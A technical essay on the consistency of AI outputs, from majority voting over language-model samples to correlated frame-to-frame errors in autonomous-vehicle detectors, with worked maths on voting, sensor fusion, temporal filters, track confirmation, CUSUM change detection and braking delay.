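Suppose a model is sampled five times on a question with two possible answers, and each sample is independently right with probability *p*. If *p* is 60%, a three-to-two majority is right 60% of the time and a unanimous answer 88% of the time. If *p* is 40%, a unanimous answer is right only 12% of the time. A user who sees five matching answers usually doesn't know *p*, so can't tell these two cases apart.

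### Keeping or removing the randomness

A fixed output is easier to check. *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model*, a study of emergency triage for children, ran its model at temperature zero and got identical results on every repeat. According to the study, this simplifies audit trails and case reviews, but perfect agreement is no evidence against systematic error. Fixing the output also means that everyone who submits the same note gets the same advice, even when it is wrong. For example, a model sampled at a nonzero temperature might give the correct one-word answer with a probability of 40% and a particular wrong one with a probability of 60%. Sampling would then give correct advice to about 40% of users, while greedy decoding would give it to none.

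In longer outputs, greedy decoding can also miss good answers that the model would often produce by sampling. *Greedy Decoding Hides Good Plans* (2026) finds that when vision-language models plan a car's path step by step, uncertainty about when to set off makes greedy decoding choose to wait repeatedly. If a model gives "wait" a 60% probability and "go" 40% at each of five steps, the car never sets off under greedy decoding, although only 8% of sampled plans would wait through all five steps (0.6⁵). The paper's method samples several plans and checks them to select one. On the driving benchmark NAVSIM, it reduced the average distance between the planned and reference paths by 9 to 25% for three models, though a smaller distance does not by itself show that the plans are safer.

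Clinicians can also use disagreement between samples to identify cases that need review. In Janiszewski and colleagues' test, sending a nurse every note that received differing answers would have caught all 10 unstable notes, but none of the 12 that GPT-5.2 got wrong every time.

Janiszewski and colleagues built a triage system that limits what the randomness can affect. Their model selects a clinical guideline and answers its yes-or-no questions, and a fixed rule then sets the urgency level to that of the most urgent question answered "yes". The urgency level changed between runs for only 3 of the 50 notes, and average accuracy was 96.6%. But the notes were written to test those same guidelines. Accuracy was 41% and 58% on two outside sets of cases, which clinical experts considered to lack the detail the guidelines need.

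## Why errors persist across frames and what voting can achieve

A vote over several sampled answers improves a language model's accuracy when the samples are independent and each is more likely right than wrong. A vote over consecutive video frames removes far fewer of a detector's errors than it would if the frames were independent. For example, a system could report a pedestrian whenever the detector finds her in at least three of the last five frames. If the detector misses her in one frame, whatever caused the miss is usually still present a tenth of a second later.

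### What consecutive frames have in common

A pedestrian's pose, clothes and lighting hardly change between two frames a tenth of a second apart. She is still standing in front of the same hedge, with her legs hidden by the same parked car. If the detector handles that combination badly because its training data contained few similar cases, it will tend to do so in every frame. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detection, calculates separate miss rates for different poses and degrees of occlusion, both of which usually last for many frames.

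Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe detections at nearby times as "highly correlated", though they don't give a measured correlation. In one example from the KITTI driving recordings, a LiDAR detector loses a distant black car for three frames and then finds it again. They attribute the gap to the car's distance and colour, since black surfaces absorb laser light.

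False positives persist too. In another KITTI scene, a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together looked enough like a car for the detector to report one repeatedly until the viewing angle changed. Each detection had a confidence of about 0.15. In a simplified calculation by Motro and Ghosh, a tracker that treats four such detections as independent evidence calculates a 99.8% probability that the car is real.

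### A two-state model of misses

A simple model of persistence has two states, "detected" and "missed", and the chance of each state in the next frame depends only on the current one. Let *p* be the share of frames in which the detector misses the object. Let *r* be the correlation between one frame and the next, counting a miss as 1 and a detection as 0. By the definition of correlation,

*r* = (*P*(miss, then miss) − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

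Dividing the probability of two consecutive misses by *p* gives the chance of a miss after a miss:

*P*(miss after a miss) = *p* + *r*(1 − *p*)

The chance of a miss after a detection is *p*(1 − *r*). If *r* is 0, the frames are independent, and if *r* is 1, the state never changes.

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the frames are independent, the chance of five misses in a row is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. With *r* = 0.9, the chance of a miss after a miss is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.91, and the chance of five in a row is 0.1 × 0.91⁴, or 0.069, almost 7,000 times as high. The last column of the table gives the chance that a majority vote over five frames misses the pedestrian.

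| Correlation *r* | Miss after a miss | Average gap | Five misses in a row | Vote over five frames misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.1 frames | 0.001% | 0.86% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 2.2 frames | 0.92% | 6.3% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 11.1 frames | 6.9% | 9.8% |

With independent frames, the vote cuts the miss rate from 10% to 0.86%. At *r* = 0.9, the vote cuts it only to 9.8%, because most windows of five frames contain either no misses or five.

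Persistence also makes the output look steadier. The share of adjacent frames with different states is 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), which is 18% for independent frames and 1.8% at *r* = 0.9. The second detector would therefore score ten times better on a measure that counts status changes, although its gaps last ten times as long.

A long gap in detection can cause a crash. In a safety case that Salvi and colleagues use, a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. At a miss rate of 10%, the chance of missing the vehicle in all 14 frames of a given series is 10⁻¹⁴ if misses are independent and 2.9% at *r* = 0.9.

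### Evidence from real detectors

The value of 0.9 is only an illustration, but published consistency scores allow a rough estimate. The highest score in the tests by Tung, Goel and colleagues was 97.1%, so 2.9% of adjacent pairs differed. If that detector missed 30% of the labelled people, *r* was about 0.93, and if it missed 10%, *r* was about 0.84. For the lowest score, 83.2%, the same miss rates give 0.60 and 0.07. A consistency score is therefore little help in estimating persistence without the miss rate.

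Yatbaz and colleagues provide indirect evidence from CenterPoint, a LiDAR detector. They trained a monitor to detect, from CenterPoint's internal activity, when CenterPoint was missing an object in the area ahead of the car, then had it predict misses up to 2.5 seconds later. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random frame with a miss above a random frame without one, so random guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC was 0.692 for the current frame and 0.668 for a frame 2.5 seconds ahead. They note that persistent errors may partly explain the later score. A monitor that detected a current miss would often be right about the later frame because the miss had not ended.

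Researchers also build perception error models, which imitate a detector's mistakes so that engineers can test a vehicle without simulating its sensors. *EMPERROR* (2024) describes a model that generates errors to suit the scene. This model reproduced the precision and the position and velocity errors of the camera-based detector DETR3D more closely than a simpler model with Gaussian noise. This suggests that the errors depend on the surroundings, which change slowly compared with the frame rate. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents misses with a continuous-time version of the two-state chain. In such a chain, a gap in detection that has lasted two seconds is as likely to end in the next tenth of a second as one that has just begun. Real gaps may not behave this way, since a pedestrian behind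 a parked van stays hidden until she or the car has moved far enough.

### Which errors a vote removes

A vote works well on isolated errors. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies one kind, in which an object's score drops in a frame but is at least 0.5 in the frames immediately before and after. A vote over five frames still reports an object that was missed in one of them, and it also removes a false positive that appears in only one.

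Objects that the detector misses more often than not are a different matter. Suppose nine out of ten pedestrians are easy to detect, and the detector misses each of them in 2% of frames. The tenth wears dark clothes at night, and the detector misses her in 82%. The overall miss rate is again 10%. Even if the misses for each person are independent from frame to frame, a vote over five frames has opposite effects on the two groups:

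| Pedestrians | Single frame misses | Vote over five frames misses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect (90%) | 2% | 0.008% |
| Hard to detect (10%) | 82% | 96% |
| All | 10% | 9.6% |

The vote almost eliminates misses of the easy pedestrians but makes the hard one even less likely to appear in the output, and a longer vote would make it less likely still. A long enough vote does help in the two-state model, because the correlation between frames *k* apart is *r*ᵏ, which shrinks as *k* grows. At *r* = 0.9 and 10 frames a second, the correlation falls to about 0.1 after 2.2 seconds. Five frames at that spacing would be nearly independent, but they would span almost nine seconds, far too long to wait before braking.

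A system could instead report an object after a single detection in five frames. It would miss the object only if it went undetected in all five, which at *r* = 0.9 still happens 6.9% of the time. The rule would also let through more false positives. If false positives appear independently in 1% of frames, 4.9% of five-frame windows contain at least one.

A tracker can also account for the persistence of missed detections. In the example of the black car, Motro and Ghosh start with a 99.9% probability that the car exists and a detector that normally misses it 5% of the time. Treating three misses as independent gives them a combined probability of 0.05³ and lowers the probability that the car exists to 11%. Assuming instead that a car can become temporarily undetectable, with a half-life of one frame, lowers it only to 87.5%.

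Motro and Ghosh tested a tracker of this kind on ten KITTI scenes containing 281 vehicles. They scored it with MOTA, which combines misses, false positives and mistaken identities. With a strong detector, the full tracker scored 86.6. It scored 86.4 without the part that handles persistent misses, and 81.4 without the part that handles persistent false positives. With a weaker detector, the three scores were 74.7, 73.4 and 60.6. In these scenes, remembering where false detections had appeared raised the score much more than allowing for persistent misses did. The detectors date from 2019 or earlier, so the gains may differ in size with current ones.

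### A bound that holds for any correlation

A safety argument based on an assumed value of *r* fails if that value is too low. In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) avoid this by assuming nothing about how the errors depend on one another.

They consider a car that drives along a straight road at constant speed and must stop for stationary objects. In each frame, its perception system estimates the distance to the nearest object, and the car brakes fully once an estimate falls below a threshold *c*. The car needs a distance *b* to stop, and *c* is greater than *b*, so it passes through a buffer zone in which braking will still prevent a collision. The system produces at least *k* estimates there. The car hits the object only if every estimate *D*ⱼ is too high:

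*P*(collision) ≤ *P*(*D*ⱼ > *c* for all *j*) ≤ minⱼ *P*(*D*ⱼ > *c*)

The second step holds because all the frames can fail together only if the most reliable one fails. If the others all fail whenever that frame does, the two sides are equal and the extra frames don't reduce the risk. So if ten frames each fail with probability 0.001 and we have no further evidence about dependence, the lowest upper bound we can claim on the probability that all ten fail is 0.001. If the failures were independent, that probability would be 10⁻³⁰.

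In their numerical example, the car meets fewer than 0.01 objects per kilometre, and the probability of failure in the last frame of the buffer zone is below 0.001. The collision rate is then below

0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ per kilometre

or one collision per 100,000 kilometres, which meets the target they set. If the first estimate has a 4% chance of being wrong and the second 6%, the result holds with at least 90% confidence, because the two chances of error add up to no more than 10%.

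Vaicenavicius and colleagues instead assume independent errors to show that a system is unsafe. They expect errors in neighbouring frames to be positively correlated, so independence is the optimistic case. Suppose a car meets one object every 100 kilometres and gets four estimates of each object, and each estimate fails at least half the time. Even with independent errors, all four estimates would fail for at least 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, of the objects, and the car would hit them. That is about 62 times the target rate, and positive correlation would make it worse.

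The example leaves out false positives. Its imaginary car can brake unnecessarily without harm, but on a real road this can cause a rear-end collision, as Vaicenavicius and colleagues acknowledge.

### Gap length in a simulated drive

The two-state model lets a researcher change how often a detector misses an object separately from how long each gap lasts. Piazzoni and colleagues used it to hide the vehicle ahead in their 2020 simulations of Apollo. They varied the long-run share of time with a detection from 0 to 1 and the average time in each state up to 10 seconds. The vehicle ahead drove at an average of 7, 10 or 15 metres a second, and they ran each setting at least 30 times. More frequent detection stopped helping above about 75%, and gap length mattered more.

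In the two-state model, two detectors with the same detection rate can have gaps of very different lengths. At 10 frames a second and a detection rate of 75%, the average gap is 0.2 seconds if *r* is 0.33 and one second if *r* is 0.87. At 15 metres a second, the car travels 3 metres during the shorter gap and 15 metres during the longer one.

Thirty runs are too few to establish that a setting is safe, because even if none ends in a collision, the true collision rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. The results also depend on Apollo's planning software, which in another test failed to handle a pedestrian standing in the road even when it received her exact position.

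In their 2023 paper, Piazzoni and colleagues instead estimated an error model from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and used it to compare a camera, a LiDAR and the two combined.

Grouped misses also reduced accuracy more than scattered ones in a task unrelated to vehicle control. *Driving Video Retrieval for Complex Queries with Structured Grounding* (2026) tests a system that searches driving videos for a described event. Deleting a random half of the detections lowered its accuracy from 73.2% to 70.2%. Deleting one continuous block of each object's detections lowered it to between 62.6% and 67.5%, depending on how many were deleted.

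### When a second sensor helps

A second sensor can fill a long gap in detections immediately, provided it does not miss the object for the same reason as the first. For example, a camera may well detect a black car whose paint absorbs the LiDAR's light. A second detector running on the same camera image helps less, because glare or an obstruction affects both detectors.

If sensors A and B miss an object with probabilities *p*_A and *p*_B, a constant *c* can express how far they are from independence:

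*P*(both miss) ≤ *c* · *p*_A · *p*_B

If two sensors each miss 1% of objects and their failures are independent, *c* is 1 and both miss one object in 10,000. If *c* is 10, both miss up to one in 1,000. If they always fail together, *c* is 100 and the second sensor adds nothing.

A small *c* makes testing much easier. Suppose an engineer must show that both sensors miss the same object no more than once in a billion objects. If the sensors fail independently (*c* = 1), the engineer needs to show only that each misses no more than one object in about 32,000. If *c* is 100, each sensor must miss objects at no more than a tenth of that rate. But the engineer also needs evidence for the value of *c*, and direct evidence can come only from the rare cases in which both sensors fail.

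The usual argument for a small *c* is that different sensors fail for different physical reasons. Metal objects that confuse a radar do not affect a camera in the same way, and darkness that blinds a camera does not affect a LiDAR, which supplies its own light. Vaicenavicius and colleagues argue that once the weather and the arrangement of the scene are fixed, the remaining noise in two such sensors should be at most weakly dependent. The weather has to be fixed because it can affect both sensors at once. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss 1% of objects in clear air and 50% in fog, fog is present 10% of the time, and their errors are independent within each kind of weather. Each sensor then misses 5.9% of objects overall. Multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.35%, but the real rate is 2.5%, about seven times as high, and almost all of the joint misses happen in fog.

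An obstruction can block the view of both sensors in any weather. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a vehicle driving at 25 miles an hour toward a stop sign partly hidden by a person. Detection came late, and the paper calls the failure systemic. It reports a similar "initial consensus on non-detection" in some of its simulations. If the same person blocks the view of every detector, their agreement is not evidence that the road is empty.

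A second sensor can also introduce persistent false positives. When Motro and Ghosh added a sparse LiDAR to a camera-based detector, the tracking score rose from 42.6 to 46.5, but the combination scored 33.4 without the part of the tracker that handles persistent false detections.

### Estimating persistence from recordings

To estimate *r*, a tester needs labelled recordings with the frames in order. For each object, the tester calculates the share of misses followed by another miss and the share of detections followed by a miss. In the two-state model, *r* is the first share minus the second. In the ten-frame example, the detector finds the pedestrian in frames 1, 2, 4 and 7. Of the five misses that have a next frame, three are followed by another miss, as are three of the four detections, so the estimate is 0.60 − 0.75, or −0.15. If the four detections came first and the six misses last,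 the estimate would be 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. Ten frames are far too few for a reliable estimate, so a tester would have to combine data from many objects.

Combining them can mix up two kinds of persistence. In the earlier example with easy and hard pedestrians, each person's misses are independent, yet the pooled data have a correlation of 0.64 because a miss usually means that the pedestrian is the hard one. A tester can distinguish the two kinds by also comparing frames that are further apart. In a two-state chain with *r* = 0.9, the correlation drops to 0.59 after five frames and 0.35 after ten. In the mixed group, it stays at 0.64 however many frames separate the two. A correlation that levels off above zero is a reason to examine the results separately by distance, lighting and occlusion.

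The lengths of the gaps are also worth reporting, but counting only the gaps that end in a new detection leaves out objects that the detector never found again.

Persistence also means that a recording contains less information than its number of frames suggests. For the average of a long two-state chain, *n* frames are worth about

*n*_eff = *n*(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)

independent ones, a quantity called the effective sample size. At *r* = 0.9, 10,000 frames are worth about 526. If the detector misses 10% of them, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 7.4% to 12.6%, whereas a calculation that treats the frames as independent would give 9.4% to 10.6%. A higher frame rate does not help. An hour at 10 frames a second has 36,000 frames, and at 30 frames a second it has 108,000, but the correlation between neighbouring frames rises from 0.9 to 0.965. Both recordings are worth about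 1,900 independent frames.

The data of Yatbaz and colleagues show the same effect. CenterPoint missed at least one object in 13.5% of the 22,507 frames in their training set and 16.4% of the 5,623 frames in their validation set. If the frames were independent and came from the same conditions, chance would almost never produce this difference of more than five standard errors. But the frames come from only 560 and 140 scenes of 20 seconds each, so a few difficult scenes can shift the rate considerably. Yatbaz and colleagues kept every scene within one set. Otherwise the monitor could have been tested on frames nearly identical to those it trained on.

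A confidence interval should reflect this grouping. A tester can draw whole drives at random from the recordings, with replacement, and recalculate the miss rate or *r* each time. The spread of the results then includes the differences between drives. Vaicenavicius and colleagues instead choose frames at random, without regard to what the sensors reported. If each encounter with an obstacle contributes one frame and the encounters are independent, the standard formulas for independent samples apply. They calculate that a tester needs 15,922 samples to have an 80% chance of showing, with 92% confidence, that a failure rate of 0.0005 is below 0.001. Single frames give only the miss rate, however, so the tester still needs unbroken sequences to measure how long the gaps last.

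## Temporal filters and the delay they add

A temporal filter combines each frame with earlier ones, which removes many brief errors. Some delay is unavoidable, because a single frame does not show whether a new detection is a real object or a one-frame error, and a filter that ignores such errors must also ignore real objects in their first frame.

### Exponential smoothing

The simplest filter takes one number *x* per frame, such as 1 for a detection and 0 for a miss, and mixes it with the previous result:

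*s* = *a x* + (1 − *a*) *s*_previous

Here *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest frame. The system reports an object while *s* is at least 0.5.

If the detector finds a new object in every frame, *s* equals 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ after *n* frames. At *a* = 0.3, *s* is 0.30 after one frame and 0.51 after two, so the filter reports the object in the second frame, when *s* passes 0.5. At *a* = 0.1, *s* is 0.47 after six frames and 0.52 after seven, so the filter reports the object in the seventh. An isolated false positive raises *s* from zero to only 0.3 or 0.1, so the filter never reports it. The filter is equally late to drop an object that has gone. After a long series of detections *s* is close to 1, and it takes two frames at *a* = 0.3, or seven at *a* = 0.1, to fall below 0.5.

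Engineers can also smooth the confidence score, but this delays detection more for objects with low scores. At *a* = 0.3, an object with a constant score of 0.95 is detected after three frames, and one with a constant score of 0.60 after six. At *a* = 0.1, the object with the 0.60 score takes 18 frames, or 1.8 seconds at 10 frames a second.

### Kalman filtering of position and speed

Smoothing a moving object's position would leave the estimate permanently behind it. A Kalman filter avoids this by estimating speed as well. If *d* is the difference between the detected position and the one the filter predicted, the filter corrects both estimates by a share of *d*:

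position = predicted position + *g d*

speed = predicted speed + *h d* / Δ*t*

where Δ*t* is the time between frames. The filter calculates *g* and *h* from the expected noise in the detections and the expected changes in the object's speed. If these stay the same and no detection is missing, *g* and *h* settle at constant values.

Suppose a detector measures the position of a car ahead 10 times a second with a random error of 0.3 metres. Calculating speed from successive positions would give a random error of 4.2 metres a second, too large for the speed to be useful for braking. The table shows two filters that assume a constant speed. The last two columns give the error that remains while the car ahead brakes steadily at 6 metres per second squared.

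| Gains | Random error in position | Random error in speed | Position lag while the car brakes | Speed error while the car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = 0.6, *h* = 0.27 | 0.21 m | 0.9 m/s | 0.09 m | 1.0 m/s |
| *g* = 0.3, *h* = 0.05 | 0.15 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.84 m | 3.3 m/s |

The second filter gives a much steadier speed estimate, but it overestimates a braking car's speed by 3.3 metres a second, so the car behind reacts late.

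A filter that also estimates acceleration can follow steady braking. Albireo, the video detection system described earlier, estimates acceleration for the centre of each box, but Taherin and colleagues note that the prediction can still drift when a pedestrian abruptly steps sideways at a crossing. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026), which describes a warning system for intersections, reports that an acceleration estimate also amplifies measurement noise when the system predicts ahead, because the estimate's contribution grows with the square of the prediction time.

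### Hysteresis

Hysteresis can also apply to a detector's score, so that an object appears when its score rises above one threshold and disappears only when the score falls below a lower one. If the thresholds are 0.50 and 0.40, an object whose score alternates between 0.51 and 0.47 does not flicker.

Using a lower threshold for switching off can make a false detection last too long. A shadow that normally scores 0.43 would never be detected, but if a reflection lifts its score to 0.50 for one frame, it stays in the output until its score falls below 0.40. New detections take no longer to appear unless the engineer also raises the upper threshold. If an approaching car's score rises by 0.02 per frame, raising that threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 delays detection by five frames. At 10 frames a second and 30 metres a second, the vehicle travels 15 metres in that time.

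The same idea works on counts of detections. The tracker in *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) requires more detections in a recent window to confirm a track than to keep it. Tracks pass through an intermediate "accepted" state before confirmation, and only confirmed tracks appear in the output.

### Track confirmation

Under an M-of-N rule, the tracker confirms an object after *M* detections in the last *N* frames. This removes false positives that last fewer than *M* frames but delays the confirmation of every real object.

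The delay depends on how often the detector finds the object. Let *q* be the chance of a detection in each frame, and suppose that the rule requires three detections in a row. The first detection takes 1/*q* frames on average. To extend the run by one, the tracker needs another frame, and if that frame is a miss it has to start again, so an average wait of *E* frames becomes (*E* + 1)/*q*. After three steps the expected wait is

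(1 − *q*³) / (*q*³(1 − *q*))

At *q* = 0.7 the wait grows from 1.4 frames to 3.5 and then to 6.4.

A less strict rule requires three detections in four frames. *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2026) uses it to start radar tracks. Two detections, a miss and another detection confirm a track, while a detection followed by two misses clears the record. The table compares the two rules for a vehicle travelling at 30 metres a second and processing 10 frames a second.

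| Chance of detection per frame | Three in a row | Distance travelled | Three of four | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.3 frames | 10 m | 3.2 frames | 10 m |
| 0.7 | 6.4 frames | 19 m | 4.8 frames | 15 m |

Flicker therefore lengthens the reaction time even when the detector finds the object in the first frame. The three-of-four rule removes about half of the extra distance, but if brief false positives are rare and independent, they satisfy it about three times as often.

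These waits apply only if frames are independent. If misses persist as in the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.9, the three-in-a-row rule takes 8.3 frames on average at *q* = 0.7. About two-thirds of objects pass in the minimum three frames, but those the detector misses in the first frame take about 18.

The tracker in *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) confirms a track only when it is at least half a second old and has five detections. A vehicle moving at 30 metres a second travels 15 metres in that half-second. The tracker deletes a tentative track after 0.2 seconds without a detection and a confirmed one after 0.5 seconds. These time limits are set in seconds, so they do not change with the frame rate.

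### Coasting

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends lowering a coasting track's survival score with each miss and limiting coasting to a set number of frames or seconds. Coasting fills short gaps, but it keeps objects in the output after they have left, and the predicted position can be wrong. If a car ahead starts braking at 8 metres per second squared just as the detector loses it, a constant-speed prediction is off by 0.16 metres after 0.2 seconds, 1 metre after 0.5 seconds and 4 metres after one second.

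Albireo's limit of two frames reflects this growth. Taherin and colleagues used dashcam video at 5 frames a second, so two frames last 0.4 seconds. In pilot tests, limits of five and eight frames (1.0 and 1.6 seconds) left stale boxes in the output and lowered accuracy. At 30 frames a second, a two-frame limit would fill gaps of only 0.07 seconds. Taherin and colleagues advise treating the limit as a short span of time rather than a universal number of frames.

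With the detector YOLO26x, the system applied this rule in 61% of the frames in which the detector ran, outputting a predicted box for at least one confirmed object that had no matching detection. But the full system's average precision was 0.617, only slightly above the 0.609 of YOLO26x running alone on every frame with no tracker. Most of the rule's gain therefore made up for losses from deleting tracks and skipping frames, which Albireo does to save energy. The predicted boxes were also less exact, and the full system scored 3.7 percentage points lower than the detector alone on a measure that includes stricter overlap requirements. Taherin and colleagues do not claim that the system is suitable for safety-critical use.

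The next table shows the results of several filters for the pedestrian who is on the road for ten frames, using the same invented scores as before. A ● means she is in the output.

| Filter | Output in frames 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Detector alone, threshold 0.50 | ●●○●○○●○○○ |
| Smoothed detections, *a* = 0.3 | ○●○●○○○○○○ |
| Smoothed detections, *a* = 0.1 | ○○○○○○○○○○ |
| Hysteresis, on at 0.50 and off below 0.45 | ●●●●●○●●●● |
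| Three detections in a row | ○○○○○○○○○○ |
| Three of four, then coasting for up to two frames | ○○○●●●●●●○ |

Heavy smoothing and the three-in-a-row rule never report her, so their output never changes. Smoothing pulls *s* towards the share of frames with a detection, which here is 40%, below the threshold. Hysteresis does best because it uses her score, which stays close to 0.50 even when the detector misses her, while the other filters in the table use only the detector's yes or no. If her score fell to 0.2 in each missed frame, hysteresis would do no better than the detector alone.

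### The shortest possible delay

Counting detections treats them all as equally strong evidence. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a test that scores each observation by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the observation if the object is there divided by its probability if nothing is there. The test adds these scores until the total crosses an upper limit, which confirms the object, or a lower limit, which rejects it.

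Suppose the detector finds a real object in 70% of frames and reports something at an empty spot in 5%. A detection then adds ln(0.70/0.05), or 2.64, and a miss subtracts 1.15. If the tester accepts a 0.1% chance of a false confirmation, the upper limit is about |ln 0.001|, or 6.9. Three detections in a row are enough to confirm the object, but three detections and one miss fall just short. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) recounts a 1948 proof by Wald and Wolfowitz that, for independent observations, no test with the same error limits needs fewer observations on average than this one.

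Wald's test assumes that the object is either present or absent throughout, whereas a pedestrian can appear at any moment. If the sum simply ran on, a hundred empty frames would lower it by about 96, and the detector would need more than 60 frames with the pedestrian in view to bring it back to zero. The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, prevents this by never letting the total *W* fall below zero:

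*W* = max(0, *W*_previous + ℓ)

where ℓ is the contribution of the latest frame. It raises an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold *b*.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, studied rules for reacting to such a change. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, he was the first to treat the problem as minimising the worst-case average delay for a given limit on false alarms. He showed that CUSUM achieves the shortest possible delay as false alarms become rare. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give that minimum as

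delay ≈ |log α| / *D*

where α is the allowed number of false alarms per frame and *D* is the average contribution of a frame once the object is there, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In words, the delay is the amount of evidence required divided by the amount that each frame supplies. For a detector that outputs only yes or no,

*D* = *q* ln(*q*/*f*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *f*))

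where *q* is the detection rate for a real object and *f* the rate of false positives at an empty spot. The table uses *f* = 0.05 and 10 frames a second.

| Average time between false alarms at one spot | Shortest delay, *q* = 0.95 | Shortest delay, *q* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 frames (100 seconds) | 2.6 frames | 4.6 frames |
| 1,000,000 frames (28 hours) | 5.2 frames | 9.2 frames |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay. The flickering detector needs about 1.8 times as long as the steadier one at either false-alarm rate, and a filter that receives only yes-or-no outputs cannot remove that difference. An engineer would have to improve the detector, pass on its confidence scores or add another sensor. The formula is approximate and assumes that false alarms are rare and frames are independent. Tartakovsky and colleagues explain that Wald and Wolfowitz's proof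 fails for dependent observations, although Lai showed in 1981 that Wald's test is still nearly optimal in many such cases. Persistent errors still lengthen the delay, because a frame that repeats the previous one adds little evidence.

*Minimum Delay Object Detection from Video* (Lao and Sundaramoorthi, 2019) applied CUSUM to the outputs of several detectors on 21 KITTI driving videos with 917 labelled objects. Although CUSUM waits for more frames, its average delay was shorter than that of the single-frame detectors at every rate of false alarms. A single-frame detector can reach a low rate of false alarms only with a high threshold, which many objects' scores reach late or never, while CUSUM adds up several weaker detections across frames.

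Two versions of one detector, SSD300 and SSD512, performed almost identically on single frames, but SSD512 detected objects sooner with CUSUM. Lao and Sundaramoorthi attribute this to its more consistent detections from frame to frame. The detectors are old. The method also assumes that errors along an object's path are independent, so its theoretical optimality may not hold exactly on real video.

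Comparisons of delay also depend on which objects count. Lao and Sundaramoorthi assign the longest possible delay to any object the detector never finds. *A Computationally Efficient Likelihood Approximation for Target Tracking in Time-Varying Multipath Channels* (2026) averages the time to confirmation only over runs in which the target is confirmed, and reports the probability of confirmation separately. Judged by that average alone, a tracker that never confirmed difficult targets could look faster than one that confirmed them late. *A Semantic and Occlusion-Aware GM-PHD Filter* (2026) measures delay from the first detection, which isolates the tracker's delay but leaves out any earlier frames in which the detector missed the object.

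The way a test limits false alarms can also distort the measured delay. In an example from *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* (2019), a detector becomes more confident about an object in a late frame. This allows a lower threshold at the same precision, so the measured delay drops from two frames to zero, although the early detections have not changed. The paper therefore fixes the ratio of false positives to real objects.

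### Delay in the rest of the system

A filter's delay adds to the time the sensor, the model and the other software need. Measuring only the model can leave out most of this time. On a robot boat in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026), the detector took 43 milliseconds, but the whole perception chain took about 250. The intersection system took 30 milliseconds for detection, tracking and decision, and its developers put the camera's delay at a further 50 to 100 milliseconds under normal conditions.

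*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of DriveVA, a driving model, on a real vehicle with a deadline of 1.2 seconds per plan. The model met the deadline when only its own computation was counted. But the median time from the newest input frame to the finished plan was 1.50 seconds over 622 plans, and every plan was late. In 1.5 seconds, a car moving at 30 metres a second travels 45 metres.

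Combining sensors that run at different rates can add further delay. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey, gives typical rates of 30 to 60 frames a second for cameras and 10 to 20 for LiDAR, and notes that a combined system may have to hold data back to align it in time. Three consecutive frames take 0.3 seconds from a 10-hertz LiDAR and 0.1 seconds from a 30-hertz camera, although the camera's frames are less independent of each other.

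*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested driving models with artificial delay. With up to 100 milliseconds of extra delay, the models completed 92 to 100% of routes. Collisions rose sharply at 150 milliseconds, and at 200 milliseconds the models completed at most about 8% of routes. The limit probably depends on the speed and the controller, so 150 milliseconds doesn't apply to every system. But if a system is already close to its limit, waiting one more frame to confirm a prediction could make it fail.

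Software can compensate for a known delay by moving each object forward along its estimated path. The robot boat attaches the camera's original time to each detected position for this purpose. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a tracker with built-in delay compensation for a competition whose cars reach 80 metres a second, which is 8 metres every 100 milliseconds. Compensation depends on the speed estimate, so any lag in the filter also affects the corrected position. With the speed error of 3.3 metres a second from the earlier table, moving a braking car forward by 250 milliseconds misplaces it by a further 0.8 metres. Compensation also cannot help with an object that the tracker has not yet confirmed.

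### Braking gently before confirmation

A system that withholds all braking until a detection is certain uses up distance it may need to stop. In the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, for example, the test vehicle's software suppressed braking for one second. One alternative is to brake gently at first, which does less harm if the detection is false.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second and its tracker confirms an obstacle half a second after first detecting it. Ignoring brake response time, if the car waits for confirmation and then brakes at 9 metres per second squared, it stops 65 metres after the point of first detection. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared while waiting and at 9 after confirmation, it stops after 58 metres. If the obstacle was a false positive, the gentle braking has slowed the car by 2 metres a second, whereas full braking over the same half-second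 would have slowed it by 4.5. The drawback of braking before confirmation is that the car reacts to false positives that the confirmation rule would have removed completely.

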